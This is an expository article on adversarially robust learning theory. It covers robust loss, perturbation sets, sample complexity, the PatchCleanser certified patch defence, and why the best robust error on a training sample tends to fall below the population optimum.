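# Adversarially robust learning: robust loss, and how the best error on a training sample relates to the best error in the population

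## What is robust learning, and which ideas from learning theory does it use?

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose inputs an adversary may alter. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "panda" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. An ordinary classifier is good if it labels most new inputs correctly, but a robust one must do so even after the adversary has altered them within agreed limits. This requirement is stricter, and a classifier that meets it can be much harder to learn from data.

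Robust learning grew out of an observation about image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), researchers reported that they could change a network's prediction at will by altering a test image too slightly for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the alterations as small but deliberately worst-case, unlike random noise, and reports that networks misclassified the altered images with high confidence. Small stickers on a real traffic sign can also fool a network, so an attacker doesn't need access to a digital file.

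The adversary acts at test time, altering the input that the trained classifier has to label. In data poisoning, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) explains, the attacker instead corrupts the training data and leaves the test input alone. Montasser (2023) makes the same distinction for the theory in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*. The training sample is clean, and the difficulty is using clean examples to prepare for altered ones.

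### Data, classifiers and error

Let each input x have a label y, either 0 or 1, and let the data distribution D be a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). A learner is an algorithm that takes a sample S of m pairs and outputs a classifier h. It has access to D only through S. The standard assumption is that the sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each pair is drawn from D independently of the others.

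The 0-1 loss of h on a pair (x, y) is 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. The population error, err_D(h), is the expected loss on a fresh pair from D, and the sample error, err_S(h), is the average loss over the m pairs in S. The goal is a low population error, but the learner can compute only the sample error. Robust learning changes only the loss, which becomes 1 if h gives any permitted alteration of x a label other than y, and 0 otherwise. If x itself is the only permitted alteration, the two losses are equal, so ordinary learning is a special case of robust learning.

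A classifier can have low sample error and still do badly on new inputs. For example, one that stores the m training pairs and outputs 0 on everything else makes no mistakes on a sample with consistent labels. In learning theory, we therefore fix a hypothesis class H in advance, such as all neural networks of a given architecture, and compare the learner with the best classifier in H. The most obvious learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks a classifier in H with the lowest sample error. Robust ERM instead picks one with the lowest robust loss on the sample, and Montasser identifies it with what practitioners call adversarial training.

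In the realizable setting, some classifier in H has zero population error. In the agnostic setting, this is not assumed. For robust learning, realizability means zero population *robust* error, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the correct label is 1 from 5 upwards, and H contains the rule "label 1 from 5 upwards". This rule makes no ordinary errors, so the problem is realizable in the ordinary sense. But if D produces both 4.9 and 5.1, and the adversary may shift any input by 0.2, then the adversary can turn either number into the other. Their correct labels differ, so no classifier has zero robust error, and the problem is agnostic in the robust sense.

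Both settings use a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, return a classifier whose population error is at most ε above the lowest in H. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size m for which some learner can do this for every distribution D, including distributions constructed to make the learner fail.

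### Proper and improper learners

A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return any classifier. In both cases, the learner's error is compared with that of the best member of H.

The usual way to get outside H is to take a vote. Let the inputs be points on a line and let H contain all thresholds in both directions, "label 1 from a upwards" and "label 1 up to a". Now take three of them: label 1 from 2 upwards, label 1 up to 5, and label 1 from 9 upwards. Between 2 and 5 the first two outvote the third. From 9 upwards the first and third outvote the second. Everywhere else only one of the three votes for 1. The majority therefore assigns the label 1 on two separate stretches with a gap between them, which no single threshold can do, so a learner that returns this vote is improper. (The two directions are essential to the example. Three thresholds that point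 the same way always vote for the middle one of the three, and the vote never leaves H.)

### Measuring the size of H

The thresholds form an infinite class, since a can be any real number, but many of them label a finite set of points identically, so the relevant count is the number of different labellings they produce. H *shatters* a set of points if its members label the points in every possible way. The VC dimension of H, written d and named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

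The class that contains only upward thresholds shatters any single point, since a can lie to its left or to its right. It cannot shatter two points, because no upward threshold gives 1 to the left point and 0 to the right one, so d = 1. Intervals, which label points 1 inside and 0 outside, shatter any two points, because an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither. They cannot shatter three points, because an interval that covers the outer two also covers the middle one, so no interval gives the labelling 1, 0, 1. Intervals therefore have d = 2. The two-way thresholds from the voting example also have d = 2, and they cannot produce the labelling 1, 0, 1 either.

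A finite VC dimension has a strong consequence, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

(em/d)^d

different labellings of any m points, where m ≥ d ≥ 1 and e ≈ 2.718. For fixed d this grows like a power of m, whereas the number of conceivable labellings, 2^m, grows exponentially. On 1,000 points, intervals produce 500,501 labellings. The lemma allows about 1.85 million, so it overshoots by a factor of nearly four, which is nothing next to 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

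### From one classifier to all of them

How far can the sample error stray from the population error? For a single classifier, fixed before anybody looks at the sample, the answer comes from Wassily Hoeffding's inequality. The losses of h on the m examples are independent quantities, each 0 or 1, and so

Pr( err_D(h) − err_S(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 20 / (2m)), which is 0.0387 for m = 1,000. So with 95% confidence, the classifier's population error exceeds its sample error by at most 0.039. If it mislabels 10% of the sample, it then mislabels less than 14% of the population. The calculation doesn't depend on D or on how h works. Halving t requires four times as many examples.

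Hoeffding's bound applies to a classifier fixed before the sample is drawn, but ERM picks whichever classifier does best on the sample, and a classifier can do well there partly by luck. If H is finite and has N members, the probability that at least one of them has a sample error that falls below its population error by t or more is at most N times the Hoeffding bound. Setting this product equal to δ gives a margin of t = √(ln(N/δ) / 2m), where m is the sample size. With a million classifiers, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.092. The margin grows slowly with N because N enters only through its logarithm.

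That sum is useless for an infinite class, so we count labellings instead. We compare the sample with a hypothetical second sample of m fresh pairs from D. If some classifier's sample error is far from its population error, then its errors on the two samples are probably far apart too. This comparison involves only 2m points, on which H produces at most (2em/d)^d labellings. We shuffle the pairs at random between the two samples, apply a Hoeffding-type bound to each labelling, and add the bounds. The number of labellings replaces N, and its logarithm is at most d ln(2em/d).

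The result is uniform convergence. Once m is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|err_D(h) − err_S(h)| ≤ ε for all h in H at once.

(The shuffling argument alone leaves an extra factor of log(1/ε) on d, which a finer technique called chaining removes.) ERM now works for a simple reason. Let ĥ be the classifier that ERM picks and h′ the best classifier in H for the population. Then

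err_D(ĥ) ≤ err_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ err_S(h′) + ε ≤ err_D(h′) + 2ε.

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because ĥ has the lowest sample error in H. Two quantities here are easy to confuse. The train-test gap, err_D(ĥ) − err_S(ĥ), is the difference between a classifier's population error and its own sample error, while the excess error, err_D(ĥ) − err_D(h′), is how much the population error of ĥ exceeds that of h′. Uniform convergence keeps the gap small for every member of H, which makes the excess error of ERM small too. A small excess error does not imply a small gap, because a learner can memorize noisy training labels and still predict well everywhere else.

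### How many examples does a learner need?

Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, collect the classical answers. Up to constant factors they are:

| Setting | ERM | Best possible learner |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

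Ignoring constants, learning takes d/ε examples in the realizable setting and d/ε² in the agnostic setting. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 and 100,000 examples, respectively.

We can see where the square comes from by considering a single classifier. In the realizable setting, a learner can discard a classifier after one mistake. A classifier with a population error of 1% gets 300 examples in a row right with probability 0.99^300, about 0.049, so roughly 300 examples are enough to rule it out with 95% confidence. In the agnostic setting, even the best classifier may make mistakes, so the learner has to estimate error rates and compare them. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one error rate to within 0.01 on one side, at the same confidence, takes about 15,000 examples.

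Noisy labels are only part of the reason for the square in 1/ε². Ben-David and Ruth Urner proved in 2014 that even if a fixed rule outside H determines every label, order 1/ε² examples are still necessary for any class whose members can disagree on arbitrarily many points, such as thresholds on a line. When no two members of H disagree on more than K points, Ben-David and colleagues now reduce the requirement to about K^(1/3)/ε, treating d and δ as constants and ignoring logarithmic factors.

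The extra logarithm in the realizable row comes from requiring the learner to output a classifier in H. For some classes no proper learner, including ERM, can avoid it, as *Majority-of-Three* (2024) notes. Steve Hanneke removed it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) with an improper learner that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the sample and takes their majority vote. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy show in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) that three classifiers are enough. They split the sample into three equal blocks, train one classifier to fit each block perfectly, and take the majority vote. The vote is wrong on an input only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and they prove that such overlaps are rare. Their error bound is 10⁷ · (d + log(1/δ))/m, which falls below 1 only after more than ten million examples. The bound settles the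 rate but, like many bounds of this kind, is no guide to how much data to collect.

Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged to robust learning, because the robust loss of a fixed classifier is still 0 or 1 on each example. The margin at m = 1,000 is therefore still 0.039. The Sauer-Shelah bound does not carry over directly. It limits how many ways H can label m points, but the robust loss on m examples depends on how h labels every permitted alteration of each example, and there may be infinitely many of those. For any number m, Montasser constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 whose robust losses on some set of m examples take all 2^m possible patterns.

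## How are perturbation sets and robust loss defined?

For each input x in the space X of all possible inputs, the perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x at test time. The learner knows U in advance, but not which member of U(x) the adversary will pick. Montasser requires only that U(x) is never empty. In practice, it nearly always contains x itself, because the adversary can leave an input unchanged. A classifier's robust error is then at least as high as its ordinary error.

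In this notation, the robust loss of a classifier h on a pair (x, y) is a maximum:

ℓ(h; x, y) = max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The population and sample robust errors are its expectation over D and its average over the m training pairs:

R_D(h) = E[ℓ(h; x, y)],  R_S(h) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(h; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The population optimum OPT_D is the infimum of R_D(h) over all h in H, and the sample optimum OPT_S is the minimum of R_S(h) over all h in H. There may be no classifier in H that attains OPT_D, but at least one always attains OPT_S because R_S(h) is a multiple of 1/m. Robust ERM returns a classifier ĥ in H with R_S(ĥ) = OPT_S.

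Suppose again that the inputs are numbers and the adversary can shift each by up to 0.2. Let H contain the rules "label 1 from a upwards", and let the sample consist of 3 and 4.9 with label 0, and 5.1 and 8 with label 1. The rule with a = 5 labels all four correctly, but the adversary can push 4.9 and 5.1 across the threshold, so its sample robust error is 1/2. The rule with a = 5.2 gets 5.1 wrong even without an adversary but is safe on the other three, so its sample robust error is 1/4. As we saw, no classifier is safe on both 4.9 and 5.1, so OPT_S = 1/4. Robust ERM therefore selects a = 5.2 over a = 5, even though a = 5.2 has lower ordinary accuracy on the sample.

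R_D(h) is defined only if D assigns a probability to the set of inputs on which the adversary succeeds. When U(x) is infinite, this can fail even if h is measurable. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) therefore assumes that for every measurable set A, the set of inputs x whose U(x) intersects A is also measurable. This always holds when U(x) is generated by applying a finite list of measurable transformations to x.

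### Norm balls and finite lists

The standard choice for images is a norm ball,

U(x) = {z : ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ρ},

which lets the adversary move every pixel value by at most ρ. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses ρ = 0.3 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and ρ = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If they come in the usual steps of 1/255, the adversary can set each of them in up to 17 ways. This gives 17^3072 altered images, a number with 3,780 digits, so nobody can compute the robust loss by trying them all.

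For a linear classifier there is no need to try them. Suppose h outputs 1 when the weighted sum w·x is at least b. The most damaging alteration of an image with label 1 moves each pixel by ρ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the sum by ρ · Σ|wᵢ|. Ignoring the limits of the pixel scale, the robust loss is 1 exactly when

w·x − ρ · Σ|wᵢ| < b.

If all 3,072 weights are 1 or −1 and ρ = 8/255, the sum drops by about 96. No pixel value changes by more than 0.032, but every change lowers the sum. Deep networks have no comparable formula.

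A second kind of set is defined by a finite list of k transformations, U(x) = {T₁(x), …, T_k(x)}. For example, the list could contain the 13 rotations of a photograph from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 5. Computing the robust loss exactly then takes 13 evaluations of h.

### Patches

A patch attacker can set the pixels in one region of an image to any values but leaves the rest unchanged, so a norm ball with small ρ doesn't describe this attack. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) study square patches that the attacker can place anywhere, because an attacker could print such a patch and stick it on a real object. A 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 pixel colour image covers about 2% of the area. It has 193² = 37,249 possible positions and, at each position, 256^3072 possible contents.

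PatchCleanser handles all of these contents by hiding them with masks that blank out parts of the image. The mask set must satisfy a covering property, meaning that wherever the patch lies, at least one mask hides it completely. Xiang and colleagues use overlapping masks that are larger than the patch, because a set with a mask at every position would be large. For the 32 × 32 patch, their formula gives 64 × 64 pixel masks that start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each side. Neighbouring masks overlap by at least 31 pixels, so a patch that sticks out of one mask lies entirely inside the next. The six positions per side give 36 masks in total.

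One of the 36 masked copies is now free of the patch, but the defender doesn't know which one. A second round of masking settles this. Let F be any image classifier. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Apply F to all 36 masked copies. If the predictions agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one, put every one of the 36 masks on top of it in turn, and apply F again. If these 36 predictions agree, output their label.
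3. If no mask passes this test, output the most common label from step 1.

Xiang and colleagues prove that the output is correct for every possible patch if F labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. In step 1, the copy whose mask hides the patch is the clean image with one mask on it, which F labels correctly because a pair may consist of the same mask twice. The predictions therefore can't all agree on a wrong label. In step 2, one of the added masks hides the patch, so at least one of the 36 predictions is correct, and again they can't all agree on a wrong label. If step 3 returned a wrong label, the copy whose mask hides the patch must have received a different, correct label in step 1. Its 36 copies in step 2 were then all clean images under two masks, so F labelled them all correctly, and the procedure would have stopped there with the right answer.

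So to guarantee the result for one image, it is enough to check F on 666 masked images, 36 with one mask and 630 with two. An image of n × n pixels has at most n² mask positions and so at most n⁴ ordered pairs, which is polynomial in n, while the number of possible patch contents grows exponentially with the patch's area. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, use this to turn patch attacks into a problem with a finite perturbation set. They let U(x) be the set of masked versions of x and look for an F with low robust error on it. The whole procedure's robust error against patches is then no higher than F's robust error against masks. It may well be lower, because F can fail on some pair of masks in a way that no patch can exploit.

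With a vision transformer as F, the procedure labels 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, against 84.8% for the same network without the defence. The check guarantees a correct label under any 2% patch for 62.1% of the images, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes *PatchCleanser* as the state of the art among certified patch defences for images with a single label. The guarantee depends on having chosen U(x) large enough, because the masks may not cover a patch bigger than the defender assumed.

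Enlarging U(x) can only raise the robust loss. Xiang and colleagues also cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels, using masks of six shapes. On 500 ImageNet images, the share with a guarantee falls from 68.2% for 1% squares to 49.8% for all such rectangles. The larger U(x) makes some drop unavoidable, but part of it may come from the check itself, which is harder for F to pass when the masks are more varied.

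### Which label should the prediction match?

The robust loss compares the prediction on the altered input z with y, the label of the original x. This is not the only option. Suppose a true rule c labels every point of X, including the altered ones. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions of an adversarial error, which compare h(z) with three different labels. We can see how far apart they are on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10, with "label 1 from 5 upwards" as the true rule and shifts of up to 0.2:

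| Definition | The adversary succeeds if | Error if h is the true rule | Error if h always outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance (the robust loss) | h(z) ≠ c(x) | 4% | 50% |
| Prediction change | h(z) ≠ h(x) | 4% | 0% |
| Error region | h(z) ≠ c(z) | 0% | 52% |

If the adversary shifts the input 4.9 to 5.1, a classifier identical to the true rule outputs 1. The label of 4.9 is 0, so the robust loss is 1. But the true label of 5.1 is 1, so there is no error under the error-region definition. The same happens for every input within 0.2 of the threshold. These inputs cover a length of 0.4 out of 10, which gives the 4%.

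The right definition depends on whether the adversary changes the quantity itself or only its measurement. If the quantity changes, 1 is the correct label, and the robust loss penalizes the classifier for predicting it. If only the measurement changes, we still want the original label, so the robust loss is the sensible choice. In the cases that motivated the field, the alteration doesn't change the true label. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, so c(z) = c(x), and the robust loss and the error-region definition agree. If h also classifies x correctly, the prediction-change definition agrees with them too.

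Prediction change has a different weakness, shown in the last column, which is that a classifier that ignores its input is perfectly robust. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) notes that much of the work on adversarial examples nevertheless relies on this definition. The definition doesn't depend on whether h(x) was correct, so an alteration that turns a wrong prediction into a right one counts as a success for the adversary.

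The error-region definition is also usually hard to apply in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, the altered inputs have no labels to compare h(z) with. The robust loss needs only the label y that comes with the training example, which makes it convenient for a theory of learning from samples. But whoever chooses U(x) has to make sure that the alterations in it preserve the label.

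### The maximum is not the average

Suppose a classifier mislabels exactly one of the 13 rotations of every photograph. Its average error over the rotations is 1/13, or 7.7%, but its robust error is 100%, because the adversary always picks the bad rotation. In general, if U(x) has k elements, then

average error on U(x) ≤ robust loss ≤ k · (average error on U(x)).

The average error and the robust error are either both zero or may differ by a factor of up to k. This matters for the popular shortcut of adding altered copies of the training examples to the sample and running ordinary ERM on the enlarged sample. Xiang and colleagues train F this way, using pairs of masks at random positions. If some classifier in H labels every altered copy correctly, and the sample contains all of them, the shortcut works because ERM finds a classifier with zero average error, and therefore zero robust error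 on the sample.

In the agnostic setting the shortcut can fail badly. Ahmadi and colleagues show this with 2n training examples on a line, each with n alterations, and a learner that chooses a threshold. They put many examples at the same point but give them different alterations, which a map U(x) doesn't strictly allow. The example is sound if we read each position as a score computed from an image, since different images can have the same score. For n = 100 it looks like this:

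| Examples | Label | Score of the original | Scores of the 100 alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | −1 | all at −0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | all at 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | one at 0, the other 99 at 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | all at 0.75 |

The enlarged sample has 200 originals and 20,000 altered copies. Any threshold between −0.75 and 0.75 classifies every example correctly except at score 0, where 100 copies with label 0 coincide with 99 copies with label 1. A threshold at 0.5 labels all of these copies 0 and makes 99 mistakes, while a threshold at −0.5 labels them all 1 and makes 100. ERM minimizes the number of mistakes, so it returns 0.5.

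The 99 mistakes at threshold 0.5 belong to 99 different examples, so the adversary can defeat the classifier on 99 of the 200 examples, and the robust error is 49.5%. All 100 mistakes at threshold −0.5 belong to the same example, so the robust error is 1/200, or 0.5%. ERM chooses threshold 0.5 because it makes one fewer mistake on the 20,200 points, even though its robust error is 99 times as high. For general n, the two robust errors are (n − 1)/(2n) and 1/(2n), and their ratio, n − 1, grows without limit.

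More data would not help, because if D is the uniform distribution on these 200 examples, the population robust errors of the two thresholds are also 49.5% and 0.5%. ERM fails here because it minimizes ordinary error rather than robust error. Robust ERM would choose −0.5, but it has to minimize a maximum, which is often much harder. Ahmadi and colleagues instead call ordinary ERM repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the altered copies that it got wrong.

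### A random choice and a majority vote

Repeated calls produce several classifiers h₁, …, h_T, and there is more than one way to use them. We could draw one at random for each input. If the adversary knows all T classifiers but must choose z before the draw, the expected loss on (x, y) is

max over z in U(x) of (1/T) · Σ 1[h_t(z) ≠ y].

Or we could take a majority vote, MAJ, which is a single fixed classifier with the usual robust loss. If the vote is wrong at some z, at least half of the classifiers are wrong at that same z. The expected loss of the random choice is then at least 1/2, while the loss of the vote is 1. If the vote is right on all of U(x), its loss is 0. In both cases

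ℓ(MAJ; x, y) ≤ 2 · (expected loss of the random choice on (x, y)),

and averaging over examples carries the factor 2 over to the robust errors. The factor is close to the truth in bad cases. Take 101 classifiers, and suppose that on 40% of the examples 51 of them are wrong at the same z, and that there are no other errors. The random choice has a robust error of 0.4 · 51/101, about 20.2%, and the vote has 40%.

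But the vote can also do better than the random choice. Suppose each of three classifiers is wrong at just one point of U(x), and these points are all different. At every z at least two classifiers are right, so the vote has loss 0. The random choice has an expected loss of 1/3 if the adversary chooses z before the draw, and a loss of 1 if the adversary sees the draw first, since each classifier is wrong somewhere in U(x). A guarantee for a random choice therefore has to state whether the adversary sees the draw before choosing z.

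Ahmadi and colleagues want a guarantee for the vote because PatchCleanser compares predictions on many masked versions of one image, so it needs a single classifier that is right on all of them. Uriel Feige, Yishay Mansour and Robert Schapire analysed the same repeated calls to ERM in 2015 and gave a guarantee for the random choice. The guarantee for the vote is weaker than theirs by a factor of 2.

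### Attacks and certificates

We can compute the robust loss exactly when the perturbation set is a finite list, or when it is a norm ball and the classifier is linear. For a deep network and a norm ball, we can usually compute only bounds.

An attack is a search for some z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y. If it finds one, the robust loss on that example is 1, but if it finds none, the loss may still be 1 because the search may have missed one. The share of examples on which the attack succeeds is therefore a lower bound on the robust error over all the examples tested. A better attack can only raise this bound, so evaluations combine several attacks. AutoAttack, which Robey uses on CIFAR-10, consists of four, and he runs them with 100 iterations and 5 restarts. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a long series of defences that looked strong until somebody tried a stronger attack, or one designed for that defence.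 The earlier attacks had given lower bounds far below the classifiers' true robust error.

A certificate is a proof that the classifier labels every z in U(x) correctly, so an example with a certificate has robust loss 0. An example without one may also have robust loss 0, because the method of proof may be too crude to show it. The share of examples without a certificate is therefore an upper bound on the robust error.

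Xiang and colleagues' results give a lower and an upper bound on the same classifier's robust error against a 2% patch. The defended network mislabels 16.1% of unaltered ImageNet validation images, and because leaving an image unchanged is a permitted attack, this is a lower bound on its robust error. The two-mask check certifies 62.1% of the images, so the robust error is at most 37.9%. Deciding the remaining 21.8% of images would require finding either patches that work or a finer method of proof.

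The results so far apply only to a fixed set of test images. To bound the robust error in the population, we apply Hoeffding's inequality again, this time to the event that a new image has no certificate. With 50,000 test images and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.55 percentage points, so the population robust error is at most about 38.5%, provided that the images are an i.i.d. sample and were not used to train or choose the classifier. At this sample size, nearly all of the uncertainty about the classifier's robust error comes from the gap between the lower bound from the attack and the upper bound from the certificates.

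## Why does the best robust error on a sample differ from the best in the population?

Suppose that only two inputs ever occur, 0 with label 0 and 1 with label 1, and that D produces each of them half of the time. H contains the thresholds "label 1 from a upwards". Without an adversary this problem is trivial, because the threshold a = 0.5 makes no mistakes in the population or on any sample. Now let the adversary shift each input by up to 0.6. U(0) then runs from −0.6 to 0.6 and U(1) from 0.4 to 1.6. These sets overlap, and no threshold is safe on both inputs:

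| Threshold | Safe on input 0? | Safe on input 1? | Population robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0.4 | no | yes | 0.5 |
| 0.4 < a ≤ 0.6 | no | no | 1 |
| a > 0.6 | yes | no | 0.5 |

The population optimum OPT_D is therefore 0.5. The threshold a = 0.5 makes no ordinary errors but has the highest possible robust error, because the adversary can push either input across it. A richer H wouldn't help, because the adversary can move both inputs to 0.5. With a radius below 0.5, the sets would not overlap and OPT_D would be 0.

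The sample optimum OPT_S depends on which examples we happen to draw. If K of the m examples have input 0, then thresholds up to 0.4 have a sample robust error of K/m, and thresholds above 0.6 have (m − K)/m. Robust ERM gives up on whichever input is rarer in the sample, so

OPT_S = min(K, m − K)/m.

The best error on the sample never exceeds 0.5, the best error in the population, and equals it only if the sample splits evenly. Ten examples split evenly with probability 252/1024, so the best sample error is below the best population error in about three samples out of four.

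### Three differences that are easy to confuse

The difference of optima, OPT_D − OPT_S, is the lowest robust error H can achieve in the population minus the lowest it can achieve on the sample, so it doesn't depend on the learner. A particular classifier h has a train-test gap, R_D(h) − R_S(h), and an excess robust error, R_D(h) − OPT_D. Montasser's definition of agnostic robust learning limits only the excess robust error, whereas a practitioner who compares robust error on training and test data is estimating the train-test gap.

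Take a sample with four 0s and six 1s. OPT_S is 0.4, so the difference of optima is 0.1. Here are three thresholds that a learner might return:

| Threshold | Sample robust error | Population robust error | Train-test gap | Excess robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a = 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |

Robust ERM returns a threshold such as 0.3, which has a positive gap even though no classifier has lower robust error in the population. The threshold 0.5 has a large excess but no gap, because it fails on every example in both the sample and the population.

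The difference between the optima can also be zero when the gap and the excess are both close to 1. Suppose D draws whole numbers uniformly from 1 to a million, all with label 0, and the adversary can shift them by up to 0.2. H contains the rule that always outputs 0. It also contains every rule that outputs 0 within 0.2 of at most 100 chosen whole numbers and 1 everywhere else. The constant rule has a robust error of 0 on every sample and in the population, so both optima are 0. But given 100 examples, robust ERM may instead return the rule that memorizes them, which has a robust error of 0 on the sample but at least 0.9999 in the population.

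For robust ERM, one identity connects all of this. Its classifier ĥ satisfies R_S(ĥ) = OPT_S, and so

R_D(ĥ) − R_S(ĥ) = (R_D(ĥ) − OPT_D) + (OPT_D − OPT_S).

The train-test gap of robust ERM is its excess robust error plus the difference of optima. A large gap therefore doesn't imply that H contains a better classifier than the ĥ that robust ERM returns. In the two-point problem, the whole gap is the difference of optima, and no classifier in H has lower population robust error than ĥ. In the memorization problem, H contains a perfect classifier that robust ERM doesn't return, and the whole gap is excess robust error.

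### Why the sample optimum is too low on average

Take any classifier h in H. On every sample, OPT_S ≤ R_S(h), because OPT_S is a minimum over a class that includes h. Now average both sides over all samples of size m. The average of R_S(h) is R_D(h), so E[OPT_S] ≤ R_D(h). This holds for every h in H, including classifiers whose population robust error is as close to OPT_D as we like. Therefore

E[OPT_S] ≤ OPT_D.

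The proof doesn't depend on robustness and holds for any class H. OPT_S and OPT_D can differ because for OPT_D we choose one classifier for the whole population, while for OPT_S we choose after seeing the sample and may pick a different classifier for each sample.

Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, prove the same inequality for problems in which a planner must make a decision, such as where to station a fleet of vehicles, before knowing the demand. They attribute the inequality to "inside information". Planners who optimize for a handful of scenarios don't have to hedge against the rest, so they expect a lower cost than the real one.

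For ten examples in the two-point problem we can compute the average exactly. There are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely sequences of inputs:

| OPT_S | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sequences | 2 | 20 | 90 | 240 | 420 | 252 |

The average is (20 · 0.1 + 90 · 0.2 + 240 · 0.3 + 420 · 0.4 + 252 · 0.5)/1024 = 386/1024, or about 0.377. So the sample optimum is too low by about 0.123 on average. The ordinary sample optimum has no such bias here, because a = 0.5 makes no ordinary errors on any sample.

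The bias is this large because two kinds of threshold have exactly the same robust error in the population, and which kind has the lower error on the sample depends on chance. Suppose instead that D produces input 1 nine times out of ten. OPT_D is then 0.1, and thresholds up to 0.4 attain it. A threshold above 0.6 has lower error on the sample only if more than half of the ten examples are 0s. This almost never happens, so the bias falls to about 0.00003.

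The inequality holds only on average. In this version of the problem, OPT_S is above OPT_D in about 26% of samples. For example, if two of the ten examples are 0s, OPT_S is 0.2, twice OPT_D.

### How the average rises with the sample size

Mak and colleagues also prove that the expected sample optimum never falls as the sample grows. Take a sample S of m + 1 examples and leave out each example in turn, which gives m + 1 smaller samples of size m. For any fixed h, the sample robust error on S is the average of its errors on the smaller samples, because each example appears in the same number of them. On S, one classifier has to serve for all the smaller samples at once. If we could choose a separate classifier for each, the average could only be lower:

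OPT_S ≥ average of the m + 1 smaller sample optima.

Each smaller sample is itself an i.i.d. sample of size m, so taking expectations gives the result.

In the two-point problem there is a formula for the average. We can write OPT_S as 1/2 − |K − m/2|/m. For even m, the average distance of K from m/2 is m/2 times the probability of an exactly even split, by a formula that goes back to Abraham de Moivre. Hence

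E[OPT_S] = 1/2 − (1/2) · Pr(even split).

A hundred examples split evenly with probability 0.0796, which gives 0.460. For other sample sizes:

| m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E[OPT_S] | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.460 | 0.487 | 0.496 |

With one example the sample optimum is always 0, because for any single input some threshold is safe. The average sample optimum is the same for two examples as for three. For instance, a sample of two 0s and a 1 has an optimum of 1/3, and leaving out each example in turn gives optima of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which also average 1/3.

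For large m, the probability of an even split is close to √(2/(πm)), so the bias is about 0.4/√m. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,600 examples, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about 160,000. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) also reports numerical experiments in which the bias shrinks slowly and can still be significant at large sample sizes. Statisticians have methods for correcting such a bias, but according to the same paper, they may be impractical when the sample is large and each minimization takes a lot of computation. Both conditions hold for robust ERM on a large network.

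### A bound that ignores the size of H

How far above OPT_D can the sample optimum be on a single sample? Let h\* be a classifier in H that attains OPT_D. It depends on D but not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it just as it would to any other fixed classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample robust error of h\* exceeds its population robust error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). Since OPT_S ≤ R_S(h\*), we get

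OPT_S ≤ OPT_D + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

If no classifier attains OPT_D, the same bound follows by applying the argument to classifiers whose error approaches it. With 95% confidence, the margin is 0.387 for ten examples and 0.122 for 100, compared with the 0.039 we found for 1,000. The margin doesn't depend on the VC dimension d or the number of permitted alterations k, so H and U(x) may both be infinite. The learner doesn't need access to h\*, because the argument only requires that such a classifier exists. For the worst-group optimum, the comparison has to hold in every group at once, so the margin also depends on the share of the smallest group.

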